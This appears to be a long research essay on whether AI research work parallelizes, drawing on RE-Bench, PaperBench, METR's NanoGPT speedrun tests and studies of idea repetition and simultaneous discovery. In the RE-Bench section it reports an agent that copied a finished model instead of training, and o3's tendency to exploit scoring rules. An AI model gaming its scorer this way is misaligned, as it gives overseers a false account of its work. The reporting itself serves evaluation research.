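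Steady growth in the past can't determine the exponent λ either. The model in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also includes β, which measures how quickly research gets harder as technology advances. When growth is steady, technology grows λ/β times as fast as the number of researchers, so we can estimate only that ratio from past growth. The paper cites an estimate of β = 3.1 for the whole economy that assumes λ = 1, but its own forecast uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. Both pairs give a ratio of about 0.3, so they fit steady growth about equally well. But if the number of researchers suddenly rose fiftyfold, progress would at first be 50 times as fast with the first pair and 19 times as fast with the second.

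A single exponent also doesn't show what causes the loss. Two laboratories could have an exponent of 0.4, one because its copies keep finding the same ideas and the other because its copies all wait for the same reviewer. Giving the copies different assignments would help the first laboratory, while adding reviewers would help the second.

The exponent is especially misleading for faster thinking. Suppose a laboratory replaces one copy with fifty, each thinking fifty times as fast. If a model treats them as 2,500 workers and λ is 0.4, they count as 23. If it applies the exponent only to the number of copies, they count as 4.8 × 50, or about 240. A penalty for parallel work shouldn't apply to a copy's speed, because one fast copy can't duplicate its own work or wait for its own reports. The real gain would still be smaller than 240 because faster thinking doesn't shorten experiments.

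The exponent also seems more likely to fall as headcount grows than to stay constant. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a thought experiment about imaginary AI companies, makes assumptions roughly equivalent to an exponent of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 employees and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. These values are guesses, but under them the fiftyfold increase from 4,000 employees helps about as much as the fivefold increase from 800. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* similarly objects to models in which each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, no matter how many there already are.

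Amdahl's law and the exponent can agree closely for one group of workers and then give completely different forecasts for a larger one.

| Workers | Amdahl's law with p = 0.9 | Exponent λ = 0.6 | Pairwise links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 435 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 63 | 499,500 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 251 | 49,995,000 |

A laboratory that had only measured teams of thirty could not tell which of the two formulas was right. The exponent is reasonable for comparing groups close in size to those already observed, but a forecast for thousands of copies has to account for which steps they can share.

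### Scoring a hyperparameter sweep

A hyperparameter is a setting that researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate. Suppose a hyperparameter sweep tests 100 learning rates on a small model, and each run takes three hours.

Its serial depth is low because, with enough chips, all the runs finish in three hours instead of 300. Many researchers would first try widely spaced values and then search more closely around the best ones. That takes six hours, so the serial depth is still low. The rating would get worse if they had to tune many settings together. Six hyperparameters with ten values each have a million combinations, too many to try at once, so researchers would have to use early results to decide what to try next.

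Independence of attempts is high, because the researcher assigns every run a different value. A run that fails because its learning rate was too high hardly affects the chances of one with a much lower rate. But runs with nearly identical values give nearly identical results, so 10,000 runs in the same range would be mostly redundant.

Checking is easy, since a script can compare the final errors and pick the lowest. The value it picks may not be the best one, because results also vary by chance. If all 100 values were equally good, the luckiest run would typically look about 2.5 standard deviations better than average. Researchers can guard against this by repeating the best few runs with different random starting points, which takes another three hours. Checking would be much harder if they wanted to find the best value for a model a thousand times larger.

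Merging the results takes little work because the useful result is a single number, and the laboratory can discard the other 99 models. Merging would take more work if one copy tuned the learning rate while another tuned the batch size, the amount of data the model sees between adjustments. The best value of each can depend on the other, so somebody would have to test the two together.

A hyperparameter sweep therefore gets the best rating on all four measures: low serial depth, high independence, high ease of checking and low merge cost.

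## Testing many short attempts against long time budgets

An experiment can show, at least roughly, whether a task is search-like or single-threaded. The experimenters fix a total time budget, such as eight hours, and compare two ways for an AI agent to use it. The agent either makes one eight-hour attempt at the task or makes sixteen half-hour attempts, starting over each time, with only the best result counted. If the task is mostly a search, the sixteen attempts should do about as well as the long one, and a laboratory with enough chips could run them all at once and finish in half an hour.

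Many short attempts can outperform one long attempt even if each is far less reliable. Suppose an eight-hour attempt succeeds 30 percent of the time. Sixteen half-hour attempts have the same chance of producing at least one success if each succeeds only 2.2 percent of the time, provided that they fail independently and somebody can recognize a success. But if the task takes at least an hour of steps that must be done in order, no number of half-hour attempts can succeed.

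### People and agents on the same seven tasks

In a comparison of this kind, METR's *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin et al., 2024) tested human experts and AI agents on the same seven machine learning tasks. Each task came with a working solution to improve on, a machine with up to six Nvidia H100 chips, and a way to score progress.

The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an interview with Neev Parikh of METR, describes the tasks. In two of them, people and agents had to make code run faster, by rewriting a small program that runs directly on the chip and by reducing the running time of a script that trains a model. Three were about lowering a model's error. In one of these, they had to predict the best settings for a large model from runs of much smaller ones. In another they had to build a language model without using division or exponentiation, and in the third they had to repair a model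 whose table of word representations was scrambled. The last two were to train an old model to answer questions, and to write prompts and code to get another model to solve programming problems.

The 61 experts came from METR's professional contacts, leading graduate programs, and METR's job applicants. Most did a single task in their specialty. They made 71 attempts of eight hours each. A score of 0 meant no improvement on the starting solution, and 1 meant doing as well as the task's designer, who had typically worked on it for days. Experts scored above 0 in 82 percent of attempts and reached at least 1 in 24 percent.

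The researchers ran agents based on OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet many times, with runs of different lengths. To score the agents at a given time budget, they drew enough runs at random to fill it, kept the best, and averaged the results over repeated draws. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agents.

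According to Parikh, sixteen half-hour runs, each starting from scratch, did much better than one eight-hour run for all the models. An agent would write and test a solution within minutes, then often keep retrying the same approach.

People showed nearly the opposite pattern. They made little progress in the first two hours, while they read up on the problem, and much more after that. Sixteen experts with half an hour each would probably have scored close to zero. The result of the comparison therefore depends on the worker as well as the task, so one model's result doesn't establish that the tasks are search-like and may not hold for the next model.

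The experts' lead at 32 hours is based on the average best score among four experts who each worked for eight hours, so the gain from 8 to 32 hours comes entirely from parallel attempts by different people. Keeping the best of several attempts helped people more than it helped agents, perhaps because four experts with different training try more varied things than four runs of one model.

Agents did especially well at rewriting the chip program, where both models found solutions that beat all nine experts who tried. That task suits repeated attempts because each program can be tested for correctness and timed. Most agent solutions scored near zero, but agents submitted them more than ten times as fast as people did, and a few were excellent. Repairing the scrambled model seems less suitable because a perfect repair requires realizing that the table's entries are merely in the wrong order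 and then working out the right one. Wijk and colleagues warn that all seven tasks have clearer goals and quicker feedback than real research, so the results probably overstate how much research resembles search.

Keeping only the best-scoring attempt also favors cheating. Parikh describes an agent that was supposed to speed up a training script but instead skipped the training and copied over a finished model. If 2 percent of attempts cheat in a way that the scorer misses, the chance that at least one of sixteen does so is 28 percent, and that attempt may well get the highest score. METR reported in April 2025 that OpenAI's o3 was somewhat prone to exploiting scoring rules like this, so the problem continued after the 2024 models.

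### Replicating a paper

*RE-Bench* has a score that makes it easy to pick the best attempt, but many research tasks have no such score. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to replicate 20 recent machine learning papers from scratch, without the original code. They graded the results against 8,316 separate requirements, which they developed with the papers' authors and hid from the agents.

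Eight people who had or were pursuing a machine learning PhD together made three attempts at each of four papers. After a week, the researchers kept only the best attempt at each paper and let that person continue for up to four weeks of part-time work. They compared these attempts with 36-hour runs of an agent based on OpenAI's o1. The agent led at first, but its score mostly leveled off after an hour, and people overtook it after 24 hours. On three of the papers, people scored 41.4 percent after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6 percent for o1.

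The leveling off shows that o1 made poor use of a long attempt, but not that 36 one-hour attempts would have done better. Finding the best of those attempts would also have been expensive, because on a task like this, checking many short attempts can cost more than making them. Starace and colleagues put the cost of a 12-hour run at about $400, so 36 hours of work costs about $1,200 however it is divided. Their automated grader cost $66 per submission, or about $2,400 for 36, and was still less accurate than a human expert, who would need tens of hours for each.

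The software around the model also made a large difference. In the basic setup, agents could stop early, and most models often did, saying that they had finished or were stuck. The researchers then removed the option to stop and told the agents to work in small steps. The average score of o1 on all 20 papers rose from 13.2 to 24.4 percent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 21.0 to 16.1 percent. Comparing the two models in only one of these setups would have given the wrong idea of how well they use a long time budget.

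A plateau in one experiment can also affect the design of later ones. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) limits agents to one hour on a coding-only version of the same tasks because earlier agents had gained little after that. This saves money, but the experiment can't show whether an agent would make good use of a second hour.

### The price of a one percent improvement

The agents in both experiments are now old. A newer test from METR uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The model's error on unseen text must fall to a fixed level. Contestants can change the model's design, the training method, and the code, and each record builds on the last. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. At least one invention, a training method called Muon, has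 since spread to far larger models, though METR (2026) classifies many of the other records as fairly shallow changes.

In July 2026, METR used the speedrun to measure what it calls an expenditure horizon, the amount of money at which people and an agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. Money is a better basis for comparison than time here because agents work quickly but may use a lot of computing for experiments.

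To estimate the cost of human labor, METR interviewed two frequent contributors about six of their records. These took 142 hours in total and made training 9.8 percent faster. Most came after long periods of trying ideas that failed. Assuming $150 an hour and allowing for other estimates, METR settled on about $2,500 of labor for each 1 percent gain.

It then ran six models once each, starting from record 78, with a budget of up to $10,000 and five days. Each agent had 32 chips and could run several experiments at once. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 percent faster, with an expenditure horizon of $3,300, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1 percent faster, with a horizon of $2,300. At METR's price, $10,000 of human labor would have bought a speedup of about 4 percent.

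Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, also seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran the final programs. The best of many results is partly luck, as in a hyperparameter sweep, and GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions. If each timing had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 percent, the best of 650 equally good programs would typically look about 0.9 percent faster than it was, which is close to GPT-5.5's entire real gain. METR reran every apparent improvement at least 40 times to remove this effect. Without these reruns, a comparison between one long attempt and many short ones will favor whichever produces more scores to choose from.

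The older models' horizon of zero is also due more to the models than to the speedrun. The newer models had the same starting program and tools, and three of them kept improving as their spending rose into the thousands of dollars, gaining roughly the same amount each time it doubled. Even newer models may do much better, since Prime Intellect, an AI company, found in its own speedrun experiments in August 2026 that Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 far outperformed the other models it tried.

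METR had first tried starting from an older record, number 12, but found that models remembered later records. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply known speedrun improvements and named one. An agent that remembers improvements will probably make quick progress and then slow down when it has used them all, and this pattern could be mistaken for a property of the task itself. None of the models showed knowledge of the records after number 78, but the program from record 78 already contained at least one improvement made by AI, which probably left less for the agents to find.

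The exact horizons are much less certain than the ranking of models. If people could make a 1 percent gain for $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall to $120, and if they needed $10,000, it would rise to $14,400. The true cost may well be above the estimated $2,500, because METR left out around 500 hours that one contributor spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over his 18 records, that adds about 28 hours to each, more than the average of 24 hours that the two contributors reported for the six records.

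### Why a second run finds less

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) explains why a laboratory usually can't double its gain by running an agent twice, even if the agent does better than a person for $1,000. The paper compares possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach the whole tree but pick slowly, while agents pick quickly but reach only the lower part. The first agent takes most of the apples it can reach, leaving fewer for a second agent of the same height.

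The share of apples left on the tree is:

h × e^(−a − b) + (1 − h) × e^(−b)

Here h is the share of apples that agents can reach, a is agent effort (spending multiplied by how fast agents find apples), and b is the same measure for people. Suppose agents can reach 30 percent of the apples, and each $1,000 lets them find nine tenths of the reachable apples that remain. They pick 27 percent of the tree with the first $1,000 and only 2.7 percent with the second. If people pick 5 percent of all the remaining apples for every $1,000, they start far more slowly but catch up with the agents after about $7,000.

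The equation depends only on the total spending on agents, so ten copies that search independently for $1,000 each will together find the same apples as one copy that spends $10,000. No apple has to be found before another, so the agents' work is perfectly parallel in this model, but their curve still goes flat. A flat curve is therefore not evidence that a task is single-threaded, because the agent may have run out of improvements it can find.

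The ten copies match the single long run only if somebody combines what they found. Keeping the best copy and discarding the other nine would leave the laboratory with about 27 percent of the apples instead of 30, and the loss can be much larger if each copy finds only a few. Cunningham and Shetty describe an experiment in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to a training program over two days. About 20 of them helped, and together they cut training time by around 11 percent. No single change would have come close to that, so a laboratory that split such work among copies would have to merge their results to get the full gain.

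The model leaves out much of what makes research serial. It assumes that finding one improvement doesn't affect the chances of finding another, but in research one discovery often makes the next possible. The sharp limit on what agents can reach is also a simplification, because the newer models in METR's speedrun kept making small gains as they spent more. Estimates of that limit are rough too, with Cunningham and Shetty putting it at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another.

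### Attempts with people stepping in

None of these tests let a person help an agent partway through, though people in laboratories often do. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that people had stepped in during over half of its successful four- to eight-hour tasks in the previous six months. It used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded and left out those with uncertain results. Agents' success rates generally rose from January to July, but harder tasks still needed more steering.

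Agents might have completed some of those tasks without help, since OpenAI's figure counts both small corrections and completely new plans as interventions. It also leaves out tasks that failed despite help. Still, the figure suggests a third way to use a time budget, besides one unaided attempt or many fresh ones. Helping a stuck agent takes a researcher's attention, but if the agent can continue after a minute of help, that may be better than restarting it, because it keeps its earlier work.

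OpenAI's spending also shows that tests with public results have fairly small budgets. By mid-August, its median researcher was using over $600 worth of AI output a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest tenth used over $7,000. A METR speedrun run cost up to $2,000 a day, but in most runs 70 to 90 percent of the cost was for experiments, leaving about $200 to $600 of that $2,000 for the model itself. The curves provide little evidence about what happens at ten times that budget.

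### Making the comparison fair

A fair test would use the same model, tools, and starting point for the long and short attempts, and give them equal total budgets for computing and experiments. It would count the resources used by every attempt, including the failed ones, because, as Parikh points out about the 2024 results, nobody can know which run was best without running them all. It would also have to prevent agents from quitting early, check that they don't remember the answer, and remeasure the winning results.

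Each new attempt has to repeat the setup, which takes longer on some tasks than on others. If an agent needs ten minutes to read the files and get a program running, sixteen half-hour attempts spend 2 hours and 40 minutes on setup, compared with ten minutes for one long attempt. Experimenters could give every attempt the same notes to start from, but somebody has to write them, and good notes may contain part of the solution.

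The test also needs tasks that leave room for scores to improve. An agent that fully repairs the scrambled model in *RE-Bench* can't raise its score, however much time it has left. The test also needs several time budgets, because a single score doesn't show whether more time would have helped. METR notes that most benchmarks for AI research either have no human results or have them only for 8 or 40 hours of work. The system cards for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which describe the companies' tests of each model, use fixed-time thresholds like these, so they don't show how scores change with more time.

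With those conditions met, the two curves together are more informative than either alone.

| More short attempts | More time in one attempt | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Score keeps rising | Score levels off | The task is search-like for this agent, or the agent loses its way in long attempts |
| Score levels off | Score keeps rising | Later steps depend on earlier ones, so the task is largely single-threaded |
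| Score keeps rising | Score keeps rising | Copies help, and so does letting each work longer |
| Score levels off | Score levels off | The agent or the benchmark has reached its limit, and the test says little about the task |

*RE-Bench* falls mostly in the first row, though its results are for models from 2024. *PaperBench* and METR's speedrun runs tested only long attempts, so they can't be placed in the table.

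The speedrun would be a good place to repeat the comparison. Agents in one group could each spend $10,000 on a single run. Agents in a second group could each split the same amount into ten $1,000 runs and keep the best program. Agents in a third group could each make ten $900 runs and spend the remaining $1,000 on combining the improvements, which would also measure the merge cost. Five repeats of each would cost $150,000, less than the $250,000 at which METR values all the human labor behind the speedrun's records.

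## Generating ideas and choosing a direction

The agents in METR's speedrun had a fixed problem and a score to improve. A laboratory also needs someone to come up with ideas and decide which problems deserve the effort. Generating ideas looks easy to parallelize, since a laboratory can ask many copies of a model the same question at once. Choosing a direction that makes some of those ideas worth trying looks much harder to parallelize, so the two jobs need separate ratings.

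### How quickly models repeat themselves

The standard measurement of repetition comes from *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024). The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 short research ideas on each of seven topics. They used a program to turn each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and counted it as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea was above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Only about 200 of the 4,000 were distinct. The share of new ideas fell with each batch, even though the prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and told the model not to repeat them.

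A limited stock of ideas would produce this pattern. If a model could generate only 200 ideas on a topic, all equally likely, the first 460 of 4,000 samples would turn up about 180 of them, and the other 3,540 would add only the last 20. In practice, some ideas are much rarer than others. An idea that appears on average once in 1,000 samples takes about 3,000 samples to have a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once.

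Using several models should help if their ideas differ, but *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that they often don't. In its main example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and it described the answers as two clusters, one about a river and one about a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed answers from 43 models, using data shared by the original researchers. It found a river in 90 percent of the answers, weaving in only 3 percent, and dozens of rarer comparisons. Mixing models therefore did little to reduce the river's dominance. In Prime Intellect's speedrun experiments, different models also reached similar ideas.

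Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the paper's similarity threshold, which was again 0.8. In one of the paper's tests, 61 percent of pairs of answers to the same prompt exceeded the threshold, but so did 20 to 32 percent of pairs that expressed different ideas. Some convergence remains after correcting for this, though nobody has measured how varied people's answers would be. People might also converge on "time is a river", which is a very old metaphor.

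The count of 200 research ideas may have a similar weakness. The program compared each idea with all the earlier ones, and a single false match was enough to discard it. If one in 1,000 pairs of different ideas scored above the threshold of 0.8, and the errors were independent, the 4,000th idea would have a 98 percent chance of being discarded even if it was new. The researchers chose the threshold after inspecting pairs by hand, but that doesn't show how it performs over thousands of comparisons. The number of distinct ideas could be well above 200.

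Asking for variety helps somewhat. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for startling metaphors that avoid clichés, the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the answers they could classify, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

### Many proposals in one research area

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave AI agents the literature on four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025, then compared over 90,000 of their proposals with papers that people published in 2026. Agents that chose their own topics proposed work on similar topics. In one area, a model's proposals covered 36 kinds of task, while an equal number of human papers covered 200. Agents with assigned topics covered 125, and those that could also read one another's proposals covered 192.

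This wider spread barely brought the proposals closer to the research people went on to do. For the two models the paper examines in most detail, no group of proposals matched more than about 12 percent of human papers on the problem, or more than about 3 percent on the approach. Making the groups up to 17 times larger helped little. On average, their idea-matching score was 18 percent of the score for human papers compared with one another.

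Reviewers who did not know the source of each document gave proposals that resembled no human paper a score of 47 out of 100 for expected success, compared with 72 for human papers that no proposal resembled. The reviewers mostly did not see these proposals as good ideas that people had missed, although some could be.

Matching human papers is a poor measure of quality on its own, because reviewers gave the lowest ratings to the model that matched the most human ideas. The six models were mostly small or inexpensive, so the best models might do better.

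### Searches that build on earlier attempts

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs, reduces blind repetition by storing its results. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it, the system keeps a population of programs. A language model changes some of the better ones, and an evaluator runs and scores each new program. Successful programs join the population and become starting points for further changes. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), when the program database is full, the system ranks the programs by measures such as score or diversity and deletes some.

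If programs were selected only by score, the whole population might soon descend from one early success. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two techniques that help preserve variety. One divides the population into islands that develop largely separately. The other, MAP-Elites, keeps the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one.

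Copies of a model can write and test many programs at once within a round, but they can't write a tenth-round program until the system has scored the earlier programs it builds on. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether waiting for earlier results is worthwhile. They had models propose improvements to a small training program, and an automated system implemented the ideas and ran them 80 at a time. GPT-5 did clearly better when it saw earlier results than when it proposed the same number of ideas from scratch and kept the best.

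A search of ten rounds tests 800 ideas, and each training run took 25 minutes. With enough chips to run all the tests in a round at the same time, the runs need a little over four hours, compared with 333 hours one after another. But if each test took a week, ten rounds would take ten weeks, and a laboratory might prefer to try more ideas in fewer rounds.

Searching for longer did not always help. Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving over the ten rounds and cut training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 leveled off early. The task was adapted from the NanoGPT speedrun, where the human record was about 2.1 minutes at the time.

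Si and colleagues also trained a smaller model by rewarding it for ideas that worked. Its ideas improved on average, but its best idea did not. Two simple changes accounted for 51 of the 128 ideas in a batch at the start of training and 119 by the end. This kind of training could make a single copy of a model more useful but a group of a hundred copies less useful, because a laboratory with a hundred copies mainly cares about the best idea.

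### Shallow and deep ideas in the speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun's records show which kinds of ideas worked over nearly two years. In April 2026, METR classified the first 77 records by depth and origin. Shallow ideas included upgrading a software library or changing a setting. Moderate ideas adapted known methods in ways that required expertise. Deep ideas were novel or came from an unexpected field, and breakthroughs were new research that others widely adopted.

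The records together made training 31 times as fast. Shallow and moderate ideas contributed a factor of about 21, and because successive speedups multiply, the deeper ideas contributed a further factor of about 1.5. Grouped by origin, ideas imported directly from elsewhere contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0, and inventions 1.6. Inventions became more common as the contest went on, rising from one of the first 20 records to a third of the later ones.

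Shallow ideas probably suit parallel search better than deep ones. One record came from lowering a limit on the model's output values from 30 to 15. Any copy could have tried that without knowing what the others were doing, and a short run would have tested it. A new way for a model to relate words to one another is more likely to take several failed attempts, each informed by the last.

The classification can't confirm this, because it covers only successful ideas and doesn't show how many attempts came before each. It may also understate how much deep ideas contribute. For example, tuning a newly invented training method counts as shallow, even though the tuning depends on the invention.

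Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. All four were shallow or moderate, and none was an invention. This is weak evidence that agents are limited to such ideas, because if a third of recent records are inventions, four chosen at random would include none about 20 percent of the time. It is also unclear how much people directed the agents, how many attempts failed, and how much computing the agents used.

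A larger sample doesn't settle the comparison either. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had an AI system classify 540 solutions that models submitted to machine learning problems. It found no inventions among them or among human experts' solutions to the same problems. Each attempt had at most 40 hours of computing on one chip, which may be too little for anyone to invent much.

### Researchers who don't stack

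Even when a search works well, someone has to decide its goal. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions.

On deeper questions of direction, Nate Soares, who works on AI safety theory, argues that researchers with their own visions do not "stack". Two people who see different ways to solve a problem don't solve it twice as fast, because neither can easily take over part of the other's half-formed idea. A third person adds another chance of success without speeding up the first two. Soares thinks some theory needs one person working on it for years, as with Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry.

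*A note about differential technological development* describes an imaginary research program of 1,000 person-years. Researchers can split 900 of them into separate five-year pieces, but the other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years of serial work. If those four can run in parallel, unlimited researchers could finish the program in 25 years, 40 times as fast as one person. The program as a whole has low serial depth, but extra researchers can't shorten any of the four long pieces.

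Soares suggests that the worst cases may need a new generation of researchers, who grow up with a half-finished theory and are young enough to see the problem in a new way. AI systems might escape part of this constraint by thinking faster. A copy that thinks 50 times as fast as a person could do 25 years of pure thinking in six months, but adding more copies at ordinary speed would not help.

One objection to Soares's argument is that his examples come from mathematics and theory, while engineering often speeds up greatly when more people work on it, as in wartime. Soares himself expects work based on observing how AI systems behave to be easier to share. Most decisions about research direction in a machine learning lab are probably closer to that kind of work than to developing general relativity. They also depend on experimental results, so copies that run more experiments may help people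 choose a direction sooner.

Another option is to back many visions at once, accepting that they don't combine. One proposal is to form a hundred or a thousand small groups, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine learning theorist and a manager, and expect about 1 percent to succeed. If the groups fail independently, a hundred have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. The successful group still takes as long as it would have alone, and somebody has to recognize that it is right. Copies of one model are poorly suited to this plan because they may all start with the same vision, though for the same reason they may work together on one vision more easily than people do.

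Helpers can also take over side tasks for a researcher whose main work can't be divided, such as finding references, summarizing earlier work and answering questions about neighboring fields. AI copies should be good at much of this, but the gain is limited. If side tasks take a third of a theorist's week, removing all of them makes the theorist 1.5 times as fast.

### What research taste does to extra attempts

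Research taste affects how much a laboratory gains from each attempt. If 1 percent of a model's ideas work, and they succeed or fail independently, thirty ideas have a 26 percent chance of including a success. If better taste raises that rate to 2 percent, the chance rises to 45 percent, the same as doubling the number of ideas. But if all copies of the model share the same taste, they can overlook the same possibilities, and more attempts won't help find them.

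Jaffe and Sherburn measure one part of taste, the ability to design experiments on a given problem and learn from the results. The model or human expert being tested described experiments, and a separate AI agent wrote the code and ran them one at a time. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37).

This multiplier applies to experiments in sequence. Doubling the length of a run gives a researcher more chances to learn from results, while doubling the number of chips only allows more experiments per round, so the figure can't simply be applied to a hundred copies. Researchers in the test also didn't have to choose the problem, and they had a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of the eight tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, though the drop was not statistically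 significant with so few tasks.

Choosing ideas by how good they sound is unreliable. In a 2024 study by Si and colleagues, expert reviewers rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than those of human experts. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers then carried out ideas from both groups, spending an average of 103 hours on each. The AI ideas' overall rating fell from 5.4 to 3.4 out of 10, and the human ideas' fell from 4.6 to 4.0. The two groups' ratings after execution did not differ significantly when each project counted once, but the AI ideas' ratings clearly fell further.

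Models may be able to learn better judgment. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trained one model to predict which papers would be cited more, then used it to train another to propose ideas. The second model's proposals received higher ratings for potential impact than those of other models. But these ideas were rated before anyone had tried them, and the earlier AI ideas had also looked strong at that stage.

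### Signs that more ideas are not helping

A laboratory that reports a growing number of ideas may only be generating repeats. To check, it can run two batches separately and count the overlap. If each batch contains 100 distinct ideas and they share 50, the model can probably generate about 200 in all. If they share 90, the estimate falls to about 111, and more sampling will find very little. The estimate is too low when some ideas are much more common than others, but a high overlap still suggests that more sampling will produce mostly repeats.

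Other signs are an average score that rises while the best score stays flat, and proposals that cover more topics but rely on the same few approaches. If new ideas appear only after people rewrite the instructions or change the goal, people are probably still choosing the direction.

### Ratings

| Measure | Producing candidate ideas | Forming a direction |
|---|---|---|
| Serial depth | Low | High |
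| Independence of attempts | Medium | Low |
| Ease of checking | Medium | Low |
| Merge cost | Low | High |

Generating candidate ideas rates low on serial depth because even a search that learns from earlier results needs few rounds compared with the number of ideas it tests. Independence is medium because copies can be assigned different topics. It would be low if they all received the same prompt. Checking is easy when a short experiment produces a trustworthy score, but slow when a person has to spend 100 hours on an idea. Merging is easy if the laboratory only needs to remove duplicates and keep the best ideas.

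The ratings for forming a direction are much less certain, since they rely mostly on Soares's argument and a few famous cases. They apply to forming a new theory or research program, and choosing the next experiment in an existing one would rate better. Copies of one model rate low on independence, although people with different training might rate high. Checking can take years because a direction may produce nothing useful until late. Merging two incomplete visions is hard because they may rest on incompatible assumptions, and then somebody has to abandon one or find a third that accounts for both.

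## Counting simultaneous discoveries in machine learning

Untested research ideas can overlap heavily. In the history of science, one measure of redundancy in finished work is how often researchers have independently made the same discovery. Ten times as many researchers should find nearly ten times as much if such coincidences are rare, but if they are common, much of the extra effort will go into discoveries that somebody else was about to make.

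### Lists of shared discoveries

In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Kelly (2010) quotes some of their examples, including five claimants to the steamboat and six to the electric railroad. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor.

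Robert Merton, also a sociologist at Columbia, collected 264 cases in 1961. *Classics in Historiography of Science* describes his hypothesis that all discoveries are in principle multiples, meaning more than one person would make them independently, so the discoveries that only one person made need explaining. He pointed to Henry Cavendish, an 18th-century scientist who left many discoveries unpublished, which other people later made independently.

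Lists like these show that shared discoveries happen, but not how often, because nobody listed the discoveries that only one person made. Their contents also depend on what counts as the same discovery. According to INSEAD Knowledge, critics harshly attacked the 1922 list for being imprecise about this.

### The Poisson model

In 1963, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared discovery to 1,000 people reaching blindly into a tree with 1,000 apples. Several people reach for some of the apples, and nobody reaches for others. The Poisson distribution gives the expected number of apples in each group, and Price's figures come close to the counts in Merton's list.

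| Number of discoverers | Cases in Merton's list | Apples in Price's model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 or more | 17 | 4 |

The matching totals are little evidence for the model, since Price could choose the size of the tree. The model gets the relative numbers of discoveries with two, three and four discoverers about right, but it predicts far too few with five or more. That would happen if some problems attract many more people than others. Historians may also be more likely to notice a discovery with six claimants than one with two.

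Let μ (mu) be the average number of times that researchers hit each findable idea. If all ideas are equally easy to find and the hits are independent, nobody finds a share e^(−μ) of the ideas, and exactly one person finds a share μe^(−μ). Among the ideas that somebody finds, the share with more than one finder is:

(1 − e^(−μ) − μe^(−μ)) / (1 − e^(−μ))

The number of finds per distinct idea is μ / (1 − e^(−μ)).

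| μ | Ideas nobody finds | Found ideas with more than one finder | Finds per distinct idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 94% | 3% | 1.03 |
| 1 | 37% | 42% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 5% | 84% | 3.2 |

In Price's model μ is 1, and 37 percent of finds are repeats. Researchers who don't coordinate need a μ of 3 to find 95 percent of the ideas within reach, and 68 percent of their finds are then repeats. A high rate of duplication can therefore mean that a field has missed few of the ideas within reach.

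In *Abstracts 1-199*, Simonton summarizes his tests of this model. In 1978, he found that the Poisson distribution predicts almost all of the variation in both lists, and that the lists may greatly undercount discoveries with few discoverers. A year later, he analyzed 579 multiple discoveries. The results favored chance as the explanation, followed by the theory that discoveries happen when the time is ripe.

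But a good fit doesn't show how many ideas researchers missed. Computer simulations with different assumptions about how scientists communicate and how easy ideas are to find produce the same distribution of multiple discoveries, even though the number of ideas nobody finds differs between them.

### How often it happens in other sciences

Estimating μ requires counting single discoveries as well. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to do this. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63 percent said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers. Only 1.2 percent said this had already happened to their current project. If people were on average halfway through their projects, the risk for a whole project was around 2.5 percent.

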